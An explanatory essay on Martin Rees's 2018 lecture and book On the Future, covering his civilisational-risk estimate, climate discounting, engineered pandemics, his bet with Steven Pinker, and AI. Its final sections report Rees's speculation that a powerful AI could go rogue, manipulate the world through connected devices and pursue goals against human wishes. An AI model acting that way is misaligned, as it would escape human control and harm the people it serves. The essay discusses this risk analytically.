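# Martin Rees's 2018 Talks at Google lecture on "On the Future" and existential risks

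## How Rees came to give the talk, 2003 to 2018

Martin Rees is a British cosmologist who has spent much of the past quarter-century warning that new technology could bring down civilisation. Born in York in 1942, he became known for his work on the radiation left over from the Big Bang, the formation of galaxies, and the huge black holes that power quasars, the very bright cores of some distant galaxies. He held the honorary title of Astronomer Royal from 1995 to 2025, when the physicist Michele Dougherty succeeded him. He was president of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, from 2005 to 2010, and has sat in the House of Lords as an independent since 2005.

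In autumn 2018 Rees published *On the Future: Prospects for Humanity*, a short book on climate, biotechnology, artificial intelligence and the distant future of life. He presented it that year on Talks at Google, which Google describes as a regular series that brings speakers from many fields to its campuses. Searches found no recording, transcript or event page for the talk, so its exact date, place, host, length, format and audience questions remain unknown. This account of Rees's argument is therefore based on the book and on his lectures and interviews from 2018 and early 2019.

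Rees gave many talks on the book, and they covered much the same ground. He spoke at a Chicago library on 2 October, an event announced in Illinois Science Council's *On the Future* (2018). On 28 October he spoke in New York with the science writer Claudia Dreifus, an event billed in 92nd Street Y's *Martin Rees* (2018). Rees's *Prospects for Humanity* (2019) is a recording of a talk on the book that he gave in San Francisco on 14 January 2019.

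### The fifty-fifty estimate

Rees first made the argument of his 2018 talk at book length in *Our Final Century*, which William Heinemann published in Britain in May 2003 and Basic Books published in the United States as *Our Final Hour*. *A planet on the brink of oblivion* (Rees, 2003) summarised the case two weeks before the British edition came out. He argued that in the twentieth century only the leaders of a few nuclear states could cause destruction on a vast scale, but that biotechnology and computing would spread that power to small groups and then to individuals, some of whom would be malicious and all of whom would make mistakes.

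Taken to its limit, this would mean that millions of people could each set off a doomsday machine, and a single error could kill everyone. Rees doubted that the world would ever get that far, comparing such a situation to a very tall house of cards, which would fall before anyone finished building it. His more immediate fear was that a lone fanatic or a careless laboratory would cause attacks or accidents on the scale of the worst terrorist outrages. The media would amplify each one, and people would know that more were coming and nobody could prevent them, until "society corrodes and regresses".

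The book is best known for Rees's estimate that the odds were "no better than fifty-fifty" that "our present civilisation on Earth" would last until the end of the century. The estimate appears in the prologue, which eCampus reproduces. There, after describing how society might regress, Rees separately mentioned a "longer-term risk even to humanity itself", but he gave no odds of extinction. When an interviewer for Vision's *Our Fragile Future* called the odds of survival horrendous, Rees replied more bluntly that he meant the survival of civilisation and thought it unlikely that everyone would be wiped out.

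So the estimate concerns civilisation, but many people wrongly cite it as a fifty per cent chance of human extinction. The mistake appears in a podcast summary on the website of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), which Rees co-founded. In November 2026, Yetman (2026), in *A Scientist From The Early 2000s Predicted Humanity's Odds Of Surviving*, quoted the original sentence correctly, but the headline still presented the odds as humanity's. Illing (2018), in *Vox interviews Martin Rees*, and Turney (2003), in *Our Final Century by Martin Rees*, correctly gave the odds as those of civilisation.

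The book's packaging probably explains much of the confusion. One British subtitle was a question about whether the human race would survive the century. Tickell (2003) reproduced another, "The 50/50 Threat to Humanity's Survival", in his review, *A darker future for our pale blue dot*. In a Harvard lecture about ten years later, excerpted by CSER, Rees recalled that he had wanted a question mark after *Our Final Century* but the publisher deleted it. His own prose added to the confusion. Right after giving the odds, he turned to the possibility that technology might foreclose the whole future of life, and a quick reader could easily take the odds to cover that too.

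The estimate is somewhat loose even as a claim about civilisation. In the Vision interview it became a 50 per cent chance of a setback as bad as a catastrophic nuclear war. A society might suffer such a setback and rebuild within a few generations. The prologue does not define "our present civilisation", so it is unclear whether that would count as survival.

The fifty-fifty figure is also a personal judgement. Rees introduced it with "I think" and did not derive it from a model or from past frequencies, which do not exist for most of these dangers. Nobody knows the odds for engineered viruses, for example. Asteroids are the exception, and in 2018 he was relaxed about them because "we know the odds", according to the Sunday Times interview excerpted by CSER, and those odds are long. Rees told Vision that he was no expert in many of the relevant sciences, and he described his figure as a sign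 of being "very open-minded" about how the century would go. Turney called the number "pretty much guesswork". Tickell, a former diplomat with a long interest in climate, also made a personal judgement when he doubted the figure because he had more faith in human ingenuity once people recognise a problem.

A yearly risk of about 0.7 per cent would give civilisation an even chance of surviving the 97 years from 2003 to 2100. This assumes that the risk, *p*, is the same every year, so the chance of survival is (1 − *p*)^97. In the prologue, Rees made the general point that a threat which seems modest year by year mounts up over decades. He also reported that some experts put the cumulative risk of nuclear war during the Cold War as high as fifty per cent.

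By the same calculation, at a steady risk of 0.7 per cent a year, civilisation had roughly an 85 per cent chance of getting from 2003 to the end of 2026 intact. Its survival so far is therefore weak evidence about whether Rees was right, because survival was likely under both his estimate and a far more optimistic one. If the danger grows as technology spreads, as Rees believed, the early years are even weaker evidence.

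### What counts as an existential risk

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, whereas a global catastrophe is a severe worldwide setback to civilisation from which recovery is possible. A pandemic that killed a tenth of the world's people would be a global catastrophe, but it would become an existential one only if humanity died out or never recovered.

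The philosopher Toby Ord uses the strict sense in *The Precipice* (2020). According to the outline in expanding.mind's *The Precipice*, an existential risk threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential through extinction, irreversible collapse, or a lasting, inescapable dystopia. Rees often doesn't require the loss to be permanent. When he appeared on the podcast *Talking Politics*, Runciman and Carr's *Talking Politics Guide to ... Existential Risk* recorded the definition as a risk that "cascades globally and is a severe setback to civilization" and listed four kinds: climate change, the accidental or deliberate release of a dangerous organism, nuclear weapons, and AI together with other new technology. Most of what Rees fears in these areas would be a global catastrophe in the terms used here.

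Ord's and Rees's estimates measure different things, so Ord's lower number doesn't necessarily make him more hopeful. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at about one in six, compared with Rees's fifty-fifty. A person could accept both figures if, for example, they thought humanity could never recover from about one in three of the disasters Rees had in mind.

Much of the case for treating extinction as a special kind of disaster rests on the generations who would never live. Rees often makes that argument, but his worries about the coming decades do not depend on it. A breakdown of hospitals, food supply or public order would be terrible for the people alive at the time, whatever happened in later centuries.

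According to CSAR's *The world in 2050*, a notice for one of Rees's lectures, the worries he had held since the 2003 book led him to join colleagues in setting up CSER. He founded the centre at Cambridge in 2012 with the philosopher Huw Price and the programmer Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Its stated subject is closer to Ord's sense of "existential risk" than to Rees's. In an interview for the Templeton World Charity Foundation, the centre's executive director, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, began his definition of existential risk with threats that might wipe out humanity. Vision's *X-Risks and Human Destiny*, an interview with Rees from June 2017, introduces the centre as concerned with risks that could lead to human extinction.

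### The book of 2018

Princeton University Press published *On the Future* on 16 October 2018. The book opens by imagining aliens who have watched the Earth for its entire 45 million centuries, a device Rees had already used in 2003. They see almost no sudden change until the last tiny fraction of that time, when farming and then cities appear. The book then covers genetics and gene editing, work in an age of automation, space travel and the "post-human" beings who might result from it, and possible contact with alien life.

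Reviewers liked *On the Future*. Publishers Weekly (2018) called it "far-ranging but easily understood", and New York Journal of Books called it a "condensed masterpiece". Publishers Weekly also praised the book's "techno-optimist" view of humanity's prospects, though that is only half of how Rees describes himself.

In a podcast interview, Carnegie Council's *On the Future*, released on 28 September 2018, the host asked Rees whether the human race as we know it would survive the century. Rees called himself "a technical optimist but a political pessimist" and predicted a "bumpy ride", but did not repeat the odds he had given in 2003. He thought that advances in biology, computing, AI and space could help the world cope with climate change and feed nine billion people, but he was pessimistic about whether societies would use them that way.

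Rees supported the pessimistic half by comparing the present with the Middle Ages, when life was miserable but people could do little about it. Today, he argued, the wealth of the richest thousand people could greatly improve the lives of the poorest billion, but it does not. He concluded that the gap between the world as it is and the world as it could be has widened, even though health and life expectancy have improved. He openly disagreed with the psychologist Steven Pinker, an optimist about progress and his opponent in a bet on biological disaster. Rees accepted Pinker's figures on welfare but denied that they show any ethical advance. Even if Rees is right, this may not justify a pessimistic forecast, because failure to share wealth is stronger evidence that rich societies neglect the poor than that they would neglect a danger to themselves.

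In almost every interview, Rees said that this century matters in particular because it is the first of the Earth's 45 million in which one species can determine the planet's future. He told the Carnegie Council that humans can do this because there are more of them than ever, they demand more resources, and their technology gives them more power.

This is hard to dispute as a statement about human power. Rees has sometimes gone further, as in the 2003 prologue, where he wrote that "the most crucial location in space and time", apart from the Big Bang, could be here and now, because events in this century might decide whether life spreads beyond the Earth or ends on it. That claim needs more support, because later centuries will have the same technologies and probably more dangerous ones, so the first century of such power need not be the decisive one. The cosmic part of the claim also depends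 on whether life exists elsewhere, which nobody knows. As Turney pointed out in his review, if the universe is full of life, our fate matters little on a cosmic scale.

In the Carnegie Council interview, Rees sorted the century's dangers into two classes. The first is harm that humanity does collectively, as a growing population burns fossil fuels and strains the environment until ecosystems may pass a tipping point. The second is harm that a few people could do to everyone else, by error or by design, with biotechnology or a cyberattack. He expected the second to be very hard to police. Building a nuclear weapon takes huge special-purpose facilities, but making a dangerous virus might take only a standard laboratory and a few people who know how to use it.

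## Climate, biotechnology and fragile societies

The two kinds of danger that Rees described to the Carnegie Council need different degrees of cooperation. If most countries stop burning coal, the world gets most of the benefit even if a few continue, but a ban on making dangerous viruses could fail because one person ignores it.

Rees thought the collective dangers were fairly easy to foresee. In his April 2019 lecture, *Some Thoughts on 2050 and Beyond* (Rees, 2019), he confidently predicted that the world would grow warmer and more crowded. He expected about 9 billion people by 2050, up from 7.7 billion, with five times as many in Africa as in Europe. He did not predict mass starvation, because food production had kept pace with population, and he blamed the famines that still occur on conflict and poor distribution.

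His larger worry was inequality, which he called an underappreciated threat in the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Martin Rees on the Prospects for Humanity* (2018). People in poor countries can see on their phones what they are missing. Robots also allow rich countries to bring manufacturing home, so poor countries can no longer grow rich on cheap labour as several East Asian economies did.

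### Climate and the discount rate

Rees told the Future of Life Institute that he did not think climate change was an existential risk, "but it's something we should worry about". He was using the term more strictly than on *Talking Politics*, where the list of existential risks included climate change. But in the 2019 lecture he said that if countries carried on as usual, nobody could rule out catastrophic warming later in the century, or tipping points that would trigger long-term melting of Greenland's ice cap.

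He thought that most of the serious disagreement over climate policy came from ethics and economics, since most of the people arguing accept that carbon dioxide warms the planet. The crux is the discount rate, the yearly percentage by which an economist marks down future costs and benefits. At a rate *r*, damage *D* that occurs *t* years from now counts today as *D* / (1 + *r*)^*t*. Small differences in the rate become very large over a lifetime, as these values for damage of 100, seen from 2018, show:

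| Yearly discount rate | Damage of 100 in 2050 | Damage of 100 in 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 73 | 44 |
| 2% | 53 | 20 |
| 5% | 21 | 1.8 |

Rees said that at a discount rate of 5 per cent, which a developer might use for an office building, "you don't give any weight to what happens after about, say 2050". That is too strong, because damage in 2050 still counts for about a fifth of its full value, and the weight stays above a tenth until the mid-2060s. His point holds much better for the end of the century, when the weight is under 2 per cent.

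His example of someone who reasons this way was Bjørn Lomborg, a Danish campaigner whose "Copenhagen Consensus" of economists ranks climate change below quicker ways of helping the world's poor. Rees thought environmentalists were somewhat unfair to Lomborg, who does not dispute the science. He called Lomborg's position consistent given the discount rate, but he rejected that rate. A baby born today may live into the twenty-second century, and Rees asked whether it was right to care less about that baby's prospects because of when it was born.

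That objection applies to only part of the discount rate. Economists often calculate the rate with the Ramsey rule, *r* = δ + η*g*. Here δ is the markdown for lateness alone, *g* is the yearly growth in consumption per person, and η measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. Someone who refuses to discriminate by date of birth will set δ to zero. But if consumption grows by 2 per cent a year and η is 1, the discount rate is still 2 per cent, and damage of 100 in 2100 counts as only 20, because people would then be about five times richer and could bear the loss more easily. Rees accepted that expectations about growth affect the answer, though he thought the ethical question mattered most.

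He also borrowed an argument from the economists Nicholas Stern and Martin Weitzman that it is worth paying an insurance premium now to protect later generations from the worst outcomes. A homeowner buys fire insurance even though the premium is higher than the average loss, because a fire would be ruinous. Similarly, a small chance of extreme warming could justify spending that the most likely amount of warming would not.

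The insurance argument still depends on the discount rate. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 5 per cent chance of damage of 1,000 in 2100. The expected loss is 50, which is equivalent to about 0.9 today at a 5 per cent discount rate and about 22 at 1 per cent. Paying a premium of 10 to remove the risk would therefore be well worth it at the 1 per cent rate but not at 5 per cent. The argument is strongest for a disaster so bad that it stops economic growth, because its victims would then not be richer than us, which removes the main reason for discounting their losses.

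Rees also cannot easily dismiss Lomborg's case for the living poor, because he called the neglect of the poorest billion an ethical indictment of the century. His preferred policy is meant to help both the living poor and future generations. He wanted governments to speed up research into clean energy, batteries and electricity grids until the results were cheap enough for India to use instead of coal. Clean energy would also replace the wood and dung stoves whose smoke harms poor families now. He thought this more realistic than asking voters for sacrifices that would mostly benefit people in distant countries, decades later.

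Rees pointed out that governments hardly discount the future at all when dealing with radioactive waste. They require storage sites to prevent leaks for at least 10,000 years, which he found ironic when they cannot plan the rest of energy policy 30 years ahead.

### Dangerous viruses and rules nobody can enforce

Rees's main example of the harm a few people could do was gain-of-function research, experiments that give a virus new abilities, such as spreading more easily. In 2011 a team in the Netherlands and another in Wisconsin altered the H5N1 bird flu virus. Their papers came out in 2012, which is why Rees sometimes gives one date and sometimes the other. He usually said the teams had made the virus both more virulent and more transmissible. He was right about transmissibility, since the altered viruses spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for humans in flu research.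 The claim about virulence is doubtful, because none of the ferrets that caught the viruses this way died.

The researchers defended the work by saying they could learn which mutations to watch for and prepare vaccines in time. Critics replied that the virus might escape or that someone might copy the work. The US government stopped funding such experiments in 2014 but relaxed the ban in 2017, according to *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* (Rees, 2021), an article that Rees wrote with Pinker. The article also says that in 2018 a team in Edmonton, Canada, reported building the extinct horsepox virus from scratch, which implied that someone could also build smallpox.

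Rees did not expect regulation to contain this kind of work. In 1975 the leading molecular biologists, a small group mostly from North America and Europe, met at Asilomar in California and agreed on which genetic experiments to avoid. Researchers now work all over the world, often under commercial pressure, and some people alter organisms as a hobby. The equipment, unlike a nuclear plant, is small and has innocent uses. Rees concluded that whatever can be done "will be done by someone, somewhere", and that enforcing rules on biotechnology worldwide would be as hopeless as enforcing the drug or tax laws.

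Rees doubted that governments, or terrorists with definite aims, would release a contagious disease, because they could not control whom it killed. His nightmare was a loner who believed there were too many people on the planet and did not care who died.

The number of people able to cause a biological catastrophe matters so much because even tiny individual risks add up. If, to use invented numbers, a million people could cause one and each had a one in 100 million chance of doing so in any given year, the yearly risk would be about 1 per cent. The chance of at least one catastrophe in the 82 years from 2018 to 2100 would then be 1 − 0.99^82, or about 56 per cent.

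The same arithmetic shows that imperfect rules are still worth having. If they cut each person's chance by nine-tenths, the risk over the 82 years would fall from 56 per cent to about 8 per cent. The comparison with drugs may also be too gloomy, because drug laws fail against millions of willing buyers and sellers, and starting a plague has no such mass market.

Nobody has measured how many people could make and release such a pathogen, how many of them would want to, how often an attempt would succeed, or how often a successful release would cause a pandemic. The answer also depends on how fast each of these is changing.

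In his statement for the bet with Pinker, Rees guessed that by 2020 thousands or even millions of people would be able to cause a catastrophic biological disaster. GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* suggests that this was far too high for lone attackers using viruses. It describes such attacks as very unlikely at present because, among other technical barriers, it is hard to find a virus that could cause an epidemic, and synthesising it takes specialised skill.

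In a 2022 forecasting tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the typical biosecurity expert put the chance of a catastrophe from an engineered pathogen by 2100 at 3 per cent, according to *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* Superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, put it at 0.8 per cent. A catastrophe meant the death of at least a tenth of humanity, so these figures do not cover smaller disasters of the kind Rees feared. The experts put the chance of extinction at 1 per cent, and the superforecasters put it at 0.01 per cent. Both groups expected less than one laboratory escape that killed 1,000 people or more by 2050, and so were much less worried than Rees. But these are judgements too, and the hundredfold gap on extinction shows how little evidence there was to settle the disagreement.

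### Would a pandemic break society?

Rees believed that modern societies are more fragile than medieval ones because they depend on electricity grids, air traffic control, international finance and just-in-time deliveries. A failure in one place can spread around the world, as the banking failures of 2008 did.

Modern societies also expect more of medicine. Rees noted that when the Black Death halved the population of some English villages, the survivors carried on, because they were fatalistic and no doctor could have saved the dead. Today people know that treatment exists and feel entitled to it. He argued that serious unrest would begin once hospitals were overwhelmed, before even 1 per cent of people had died. He had made a stronger claim to the Future of Life Institute, that a plague that "affected" 1 per cent of Americans would bring complete social breakdown.

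COVID-19 tested this prediction within two years. Rees was right about the hospitals. In early January 2021 about 130,000 Americans were in hospital with COVID-19 and some California hospitals were rationing care, although the disease had killed only about 0.1 per cent of the population. But he was wrong about what would follow, because nothing like complete social breakdown occurred, even after the virus had infected most Americans and killed more than 1.1 million of them, about a third of 1 per cent. There were angry protests against lockdowns and lasting quarrels over masks and vaccines, but food supplies, power and policing continued.

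COVID-19 was a fairly mild test of Rees's claim about public order in one respect, because most of the people it killed were old. A disease that killed young adults at the same rate would kill more nurses, drivers and engineers, and might frighten the rest into staying at home. Rich governments also paid people's wages for months and had vaccines within a year. Rees and Pinker called the vaccines one of our greatest scientific achievements. Rees's claim could still prove true of a worse disease, but in 2018 he put the threshold at 1 per cent, and societies turned out to be much tougher than he expected.

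### The bet with Steven Pinker

Rees had made a testable prediction based on his fear of biotechnology. On Long Bets, a website for public wagers on the future, he predicted that "bioterror or bioerror will lead to one million casualties in a single event". Bioterror is the deliberate release of a dangerous organism, and bioerror is an accidental release. For the prediction to come true, the casualties had to occur within a six-month period starting no later than 31 December 2020.

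In *Better Long*, Ostertag (2020) quoted the bet's rules for counting casualties. The figure would be the highest given by the World Health Organization or the American or British public health authorities. It would ideally include people who needed hospital treatment, and would leave out deaths that the pathogen caused only indirectly. Pinker accepted the bet in 2017, with $400 at stake for charity.

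Pinker argued on the site that people overrate any disaster they can easily imagine, and that they treat pessimists as serious and optimists as complacent, so the public hears too many predictions of doom. He also counted only two successful biological attacks. A food poisoning by the Rajneeshee cult in Oregon made 751 people ill and killed nobody, and the anthrax letters of 2001 killed five. An accidental leak of anthrax from a Soviet weapons plant had killed 66. Finally, he argued that few people want senseless destruction, that fewer still have the skill and discipline to engineer a superbug, and that complicated plots tend to go wrong.

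Rees replied that a good record can create false confidence. An investor may gain a little every year and then lose everything in a day, and the danger from pandemics likewise comes mostly from rare, extreme events. He said technology and travel had also made the worst possible event larger. Even one successful attack would be too many if the damage spread worldwide.

Pinker's point about the small pool of attackers seems to me the stronger of the two arguments about lone terrorists, because every extra requirement an attacker must meet shrinks the unknown numbers in the calculation above. The argument from the past record is weaker, because even if the yearly risk had been 1 per cent since the Asilomar meeting, there would still have been a 65 per cent chance of reaching 2018 without a catastrophe.

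COVID-19 then killed far more than a million people within the period. The bet excluded natural pandemics, so the result depended on where the virus came from. When the bet fell due in January 2021, most experts thought the virus had passed to humans from animals, which would have made Pinker the winner. But Rees and Pinker agreed at once to wait, because they could not rule out a leak from the Wuhan Institute of Virology.

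The science writer Matt Ridley, a friend of both men, explains in *Wuhan wager* (Ridley, 2024) that Rees and Pinker agreed in 2022 on how to settle their bet. Rees would win if, by the end of 2024, at least two of 11 listed public health agencies had said that the virus more likely than not came from a laboratory. They took this test from a question on the forecasting website Metaculus, *Before January 1, 2025, will at least two public health agencies claim* (Metaculus, 2020). The question resolved as "No", so Pinker won.

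The rule suited Pinker. Ridley complained that health agencies do not publish odds on such questions, that China's agency would never blame a Chinese laboratory, and that one of the 11, Public Health England, no longer existed. In his reply to Ridley, the letter *Betting men*, Pinker (2024) defended a fixed test and deadline but agreed that winning would not resolve the scientific question. Pinker and Rees had both come to lean towards a laboratory origin. Pinker gave it a probability of 0.6, and Rees thought the odds had "tilted" that way.

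Assessments of COVID-19's origin remain divided. In January 2025 the CIA judged a laboratory origin more likely, but with low confidence (Klepper, 2025, *CIA now believes COVID most likely originated from a lab*). A WHO advisory group reached a different view that June. Its members wrote in *COVID’s origins*, an article carried by the University of Nebraska Medical Center, that most of the peer-reviewed evidence supports an animal origin, though they could not be certain without more data.

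Even proof of a leak from the Wuhan institute would support only part of Rees's case. It would show that bioerror can kill millions, which is what the bet was about. But the institute is a large, state-run laboratory that governments knew about and could have inspected, so a leak there would be little evidence of whether a lone fanatic could kill as many people.

### Rees's remedies

The host of the Carnegie Council podcast asked whether nations should give up some sovereignty to new bodies modelled on the WHO or the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Rees thought that health, energy and water shortages might need such international authorities, and that climate rules would work only if they applied worldwide. He was much less hopeful about regulating biotechnology because of the enforcement problems he had described.

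IAEA inspectors can watch reactors and enrichment plants because these are large and few. A similar agency for biology would probably never find a private laboratory, but it could inspect those that openly study lethal pathogens and do a lot to prevent accidents there. In 2021 Rees and Pinker called for better security and independent monitoring at such laboratories, noting that a 2007 leak from the Pirbright site in Surrey had caused an outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease among British livestock.

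Rees's fears had changed little by August 2026, when Feder (2026) asked him what his worst nightmare was for the *Physics Today* article *Multidisciplinary teams seek ways to mitigate existential threats*. He named an engineered pandemic or a breakdown of global electricity and internet networks. He wanted governments to give both a higher priority, but he still had no answer to the problem of the lone person in a laboratory, and worried about "how to eliminate the risk without intrusive surveillance".

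## What Rees said about AI, and how it has held up

The intrusive surveillance that might catch a lone biologist was becoming practical by 2018, because AI could search records and recognise faces on a scale no police force could match. In *On the Future* Rees treated this surveillance as a danger in itself. He expected a few internet companies to hold records of everyone's movements, health and spending. A stranger in a restaurant might identify other diners by facial recognition, and fake videos might become so convincing that nobody could trust visual evidence. In his House of Lords lecture of February 2019 he also imagined a machine with enough information about a person to forge their emails.

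Those warnings have held up, since anyone can now buy tools to fake a video or imitate someone's writing. Rees's comments on how quickly AI would advance and whether people would keep control of it were less certain.

### Machines that teach themselves

His main example of progress was AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go made by Google's AI laboratory DeepMind. Expert players helped program Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the Korean champion Lee Sedol in 2016, learned from records of human games and from playing itself. A year later, AlphaGo Zero began with only the rules. It played itself repeatedly, and after each batch of games it adjusted its settings to favour the kinds of moves that had won. By DeepMind's count, it played 4.9 million games in three days, or about 19 a second.

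Rees told the Lords that computers succeed by "brute force". He said they need millions of pictures to learn what a cat looks like, while a baby needs far fewer, and that they learned to translate by reading a great many European Union documents. In the book, he pointed out that AlphaGo's hardware used hundreds of kilowatts, while the brain of its opponent, Lee Sedol, used about 30 watts and could do many other things.

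"Brute force" fairly describes the training but is misleading about the play. AlphaZero, a later version that also mastered chess, examined roughly a thousandth as many positions per second as the best conventional chess program and still beat it, because it had learned in training which positions were worth examining. Anyone who thought AI worked only by trying possibilities very quickly would have expected it to fail at problems with too many to try, such as finding a mathematical proof.

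Because these programs learn their own methods, even their designers cannot say exactly how they reach a decision. Rees thought that people sentenced to prison, sent for surgery or refused credit were entitled to reasons they could contest, even if the machine made better decisions than a human on average. In his Overcoming Bias review, *On the Future by Rees*, the economist Robin Hanson objected that opaque algorithms already determine credit ratings and many medical choices. The problem is therefore older than Rees implied, but it can still do harm. A prisoner can appeal against a judge's stated reasons, and would lose that means of appeal if a program gave none.

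### Jobs

In the book, Rees wrote that machines could replace people in routine legal work, accountancy, computer coding, medical diagnosis and even surgery. He wrote that plumbing and gardening would be among the hardest jobs to automate, because they involve dealing with an unpredictable physical world. He was more cautious in April 2019, saying that machines could "supplement, if not replace" white-collar workers.

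Rees was right that coding was exposed to automation. Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026) describes how Anthropic's model Claude, supervised by one engineer, translated about 535,000 lines of a program into another language in 11 days. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, November 2026) reports that GitHub rebuilt the software behind its coding agent as more than 800,000 lines in about three and a half months. One engineer did most of the directing and estimated that the job would once have taken a whole team a year or two. Both projects replaced working software, so the engineers already knew what the new version had to do. The projects are weaker evidence about the part of the job that involves deciding what to build.

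Rees did worse on driverless cars. He told the Future of Life Institute that they might be acceptable in special lanes, but that people would take a long time to accept them on ordinary roads and might never accept them in a traditional city. Waymo, Google's sister company, began selling driverless rides to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and in San Francisco in 2023, though old European cities with narrow, winding streets are a harder test.

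His answer to lost jobs was to redistribute the wealth of the technology companies. He preferred paying people for useful work to giving everyone a universal income, and he wanted governments to employ many more carers for the old, the young and the sick, and to pay them better. He thought caring was far more fulfilling than working in a call centre or an Amazon warehouse, and could imagine this change happening in Scandinavia.

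Call centres are now shrinking, but their workers are not moving into the better jobs Rees had in mind. Revelio Labs, a workforce data firm, reported in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026) that employment was 5.3 per cent below its December 2023 peak. In the middle-income countries it studied, half the workers who moved on went to other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. The decline coincided with the spread of AI chatbots, but that does not prove chatbots caused it. The great majority of the jobs also remain, nearly three years after the peak.

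### How fast AI would advance

Rees reported that experts were split over how fast AI would improve. AlphaGo won several years earlier than its creators had expected, which made DeepMind's staff more confident about rapid progress. Rodney Brooks, the roboticist who created the Roomba vacuum cleaner, thought "real stupidity" would be a bigger worry than artificial intelligence for many decades. Rees said few people doubted that machines would one day surpass most human abilities, but they disagreed about whether this would take decades or centuries. He leaned towards the slower end, telling the Future of Life Institute that an AI takeover would come "rather slower than many of the evangelists suspect".

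In the book, Rees gave a reason for expecting delay that he took from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. A program learns Go quickly because every game ends in a clear win or loss. A robot in a kitchen could try scrambling eggs or chewing wires, and it would get no prompt sign that it was on the right track. Rees concluded that machines would struggle to learn about human behaviour because they would have to watch people in real time. Developers got round much of this by training models on enormous quantities of text in which people had already written down how they think and behave. The lack of prompt feedback is still a problem for robots, which is partly why, of the jobs Rees discussed, plumbing has been safer than programming.

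Rees had another argument for slower progress by the time of the AI for Science Forum, which DeepMind and the Royal Society held in London in November 2024. According to Kundu's *Professor Lord Martin Rees on artificial intelligence*, which summarises a video interview released the day after the forum, Rees thought the hype was exaggerated and said that technologies tend to surge and then level off. Only 12 years separated the first satellite from the first Moon landing, but human spaceflight has advanced little since. Airliners have changed little since the jumbo jet.

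The spaceflight comparison is weaker than it looks. Rees himself told the Future of Life Institute in 2018 that people might have reached Mars within 10 or 15 years of the Moon landings if the money had continued, but that the United States lost its motive once it had beaten the Soviet Union. Spaceflight stalled largely because a government stopped paying for it, whereas AI companies have a continuing reason to fund better models because they expect to make money from them. AI can also speed up AI research, while rockets don't help design new rockets.

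AI progress did not level off in the two years after the interview. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described huge advances within a single year in how long AI could work alone, how well it could attack computer systems and how much it could help with AI research.

The clearest evidence came from mathematics, where Rees had been bolder than elsewhere. He predicted in the book that computers would "vastly enhance mathematical skills, and perhaps even creativity", and suggested to the Future of Life Institute that a computer might work out a theory of physics too difficult for any human mathematician. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946, as Math Scholar's *Mathematicians address artificial intelligence* (2026) recounts. Erdős had conjectured that, for points on a flat surface, the largest possible number of pairs exactly one unit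 apart grows only slightly faster than the number of points. The model found arrangements with more pairs than the conjecture allows. In November, OpenAI released AI solutions to what Sophie Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (November 2026), called the two big open problems in optimisation.

Results like these alarmed many mathematicians. On 16 September 2026, 42 mathematicians who were Fellows or foreign members of the Royal Society wrote to its president, Paul Nurse, to express "extreme concern about the pace of development of AI". Their *Open Letter to Paul Nurse* said that none of them had significant involvement with AI companies. They wanted the society to declare an emergency, and almost 200 researchers had signed the letter by the next day, according to Times Higher Education's *Royal Society urged to declare AI ‘emergency’* (2026).

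The mathematician Ben Green announced the letter on Terence Tao's blog. Tao supported the letter but was ineligible to sign it because of past work with the AI industry. In *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk*, Green (2026) responded to the suspicion that AI companies were exaggerating the danger for their own benefit by arguing that mathematicians could see the speed of progress for themselves.

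That is good evidence about speed, because mathematicians can judge whether a proof is new and how hard it was to find. Their expertise helps them much less in judging whether a very capable AI would escape human control.

Green and Jon Keating later convened a Royal Society meeting on mathematics in the age of AI. Plus Maths' *The end of human mathematics or AI golden age?* reports a packed hall and more than 750 people watching online. In *Is AI an existential threat to mathematics?*, Luckhurst (2026) doubted that a conference was the response the signatories had in mind.

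### A machine that takes over

Rees took the possibility of losing control of AI more seriously in the book than in his interviews. He asked whether a powerful AI would stay docile or "go rogue", and whether it would understand human aims well enough to share them. He wrote that if such a machine got into the internet of things (everyday devices connected online), it could manipulate the rest of the world. It might have goals contrary to human wishes, or treat people as obstacles. Rees thought the hard part would be giving a machine enough common sense to abandon a goal when pursuing it meant violating ethical norms. He had published an earlier version of this passage in Edge's *What do you think about machines that think?* (2015).

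Rees returned to AI in a section called "Truly Existential Risks?", which was mostly about physics experiments. He told AI developers to avoid any situation in which a machine "takes over", and said the stakes were too high to ignore such risks even if they were very improbable.

He did not say how improbable they would have to be, but his discussion of particle accelerators suggests a standard. Some physicists had wondered whether high-energy collisions could destroy the Earth. Rees thought the public might reasonably demand odds below one in a billion, or even one in a trillion, before allowing an experiment that only satisfied physicists' curiosity. Axios reports that in AI laboratories, a 10 per cent estimate of the chance of catastrophe, which is a hundred million times Rees's one-in-a-billion limit, can be shorthand for great uncertainty.

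AI could do far more than satisfy curiosity, so people might accept a higher risk for it. But the risk from accelerators was also much easier to assess. Rees was one of the physicists who pointed out that cosmic rays collide at higher energies all the time without destroying anything. There is no comparable natural evidence about superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. As Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out, there is no scientific way to calculate the odds, and people who quote them may mean either extinction or the collapse of civilisation.

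### Why Rees put biotechnology first

Rees told the Future of Life Institute that "we should worry far more about bio threats than about AI". His main reason was that a few people could misuse biotechnology almost anywhere and no government could stop them all. He also expected AI to develop more slowly, which would leave time to prepare, and hoped that a powerful computer under human control might help prevent such misuse. The order mattered a great deal to him, because a rogue machine that came first would be "bad news".

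Rees also doubted that machines would want to take over. Evolution favoured both intelligence and aggression in animals because they had to compete to survive. Computers would become more intelligent through deliberate design, he argued, so there was no obvious reason for them to become aggressive.

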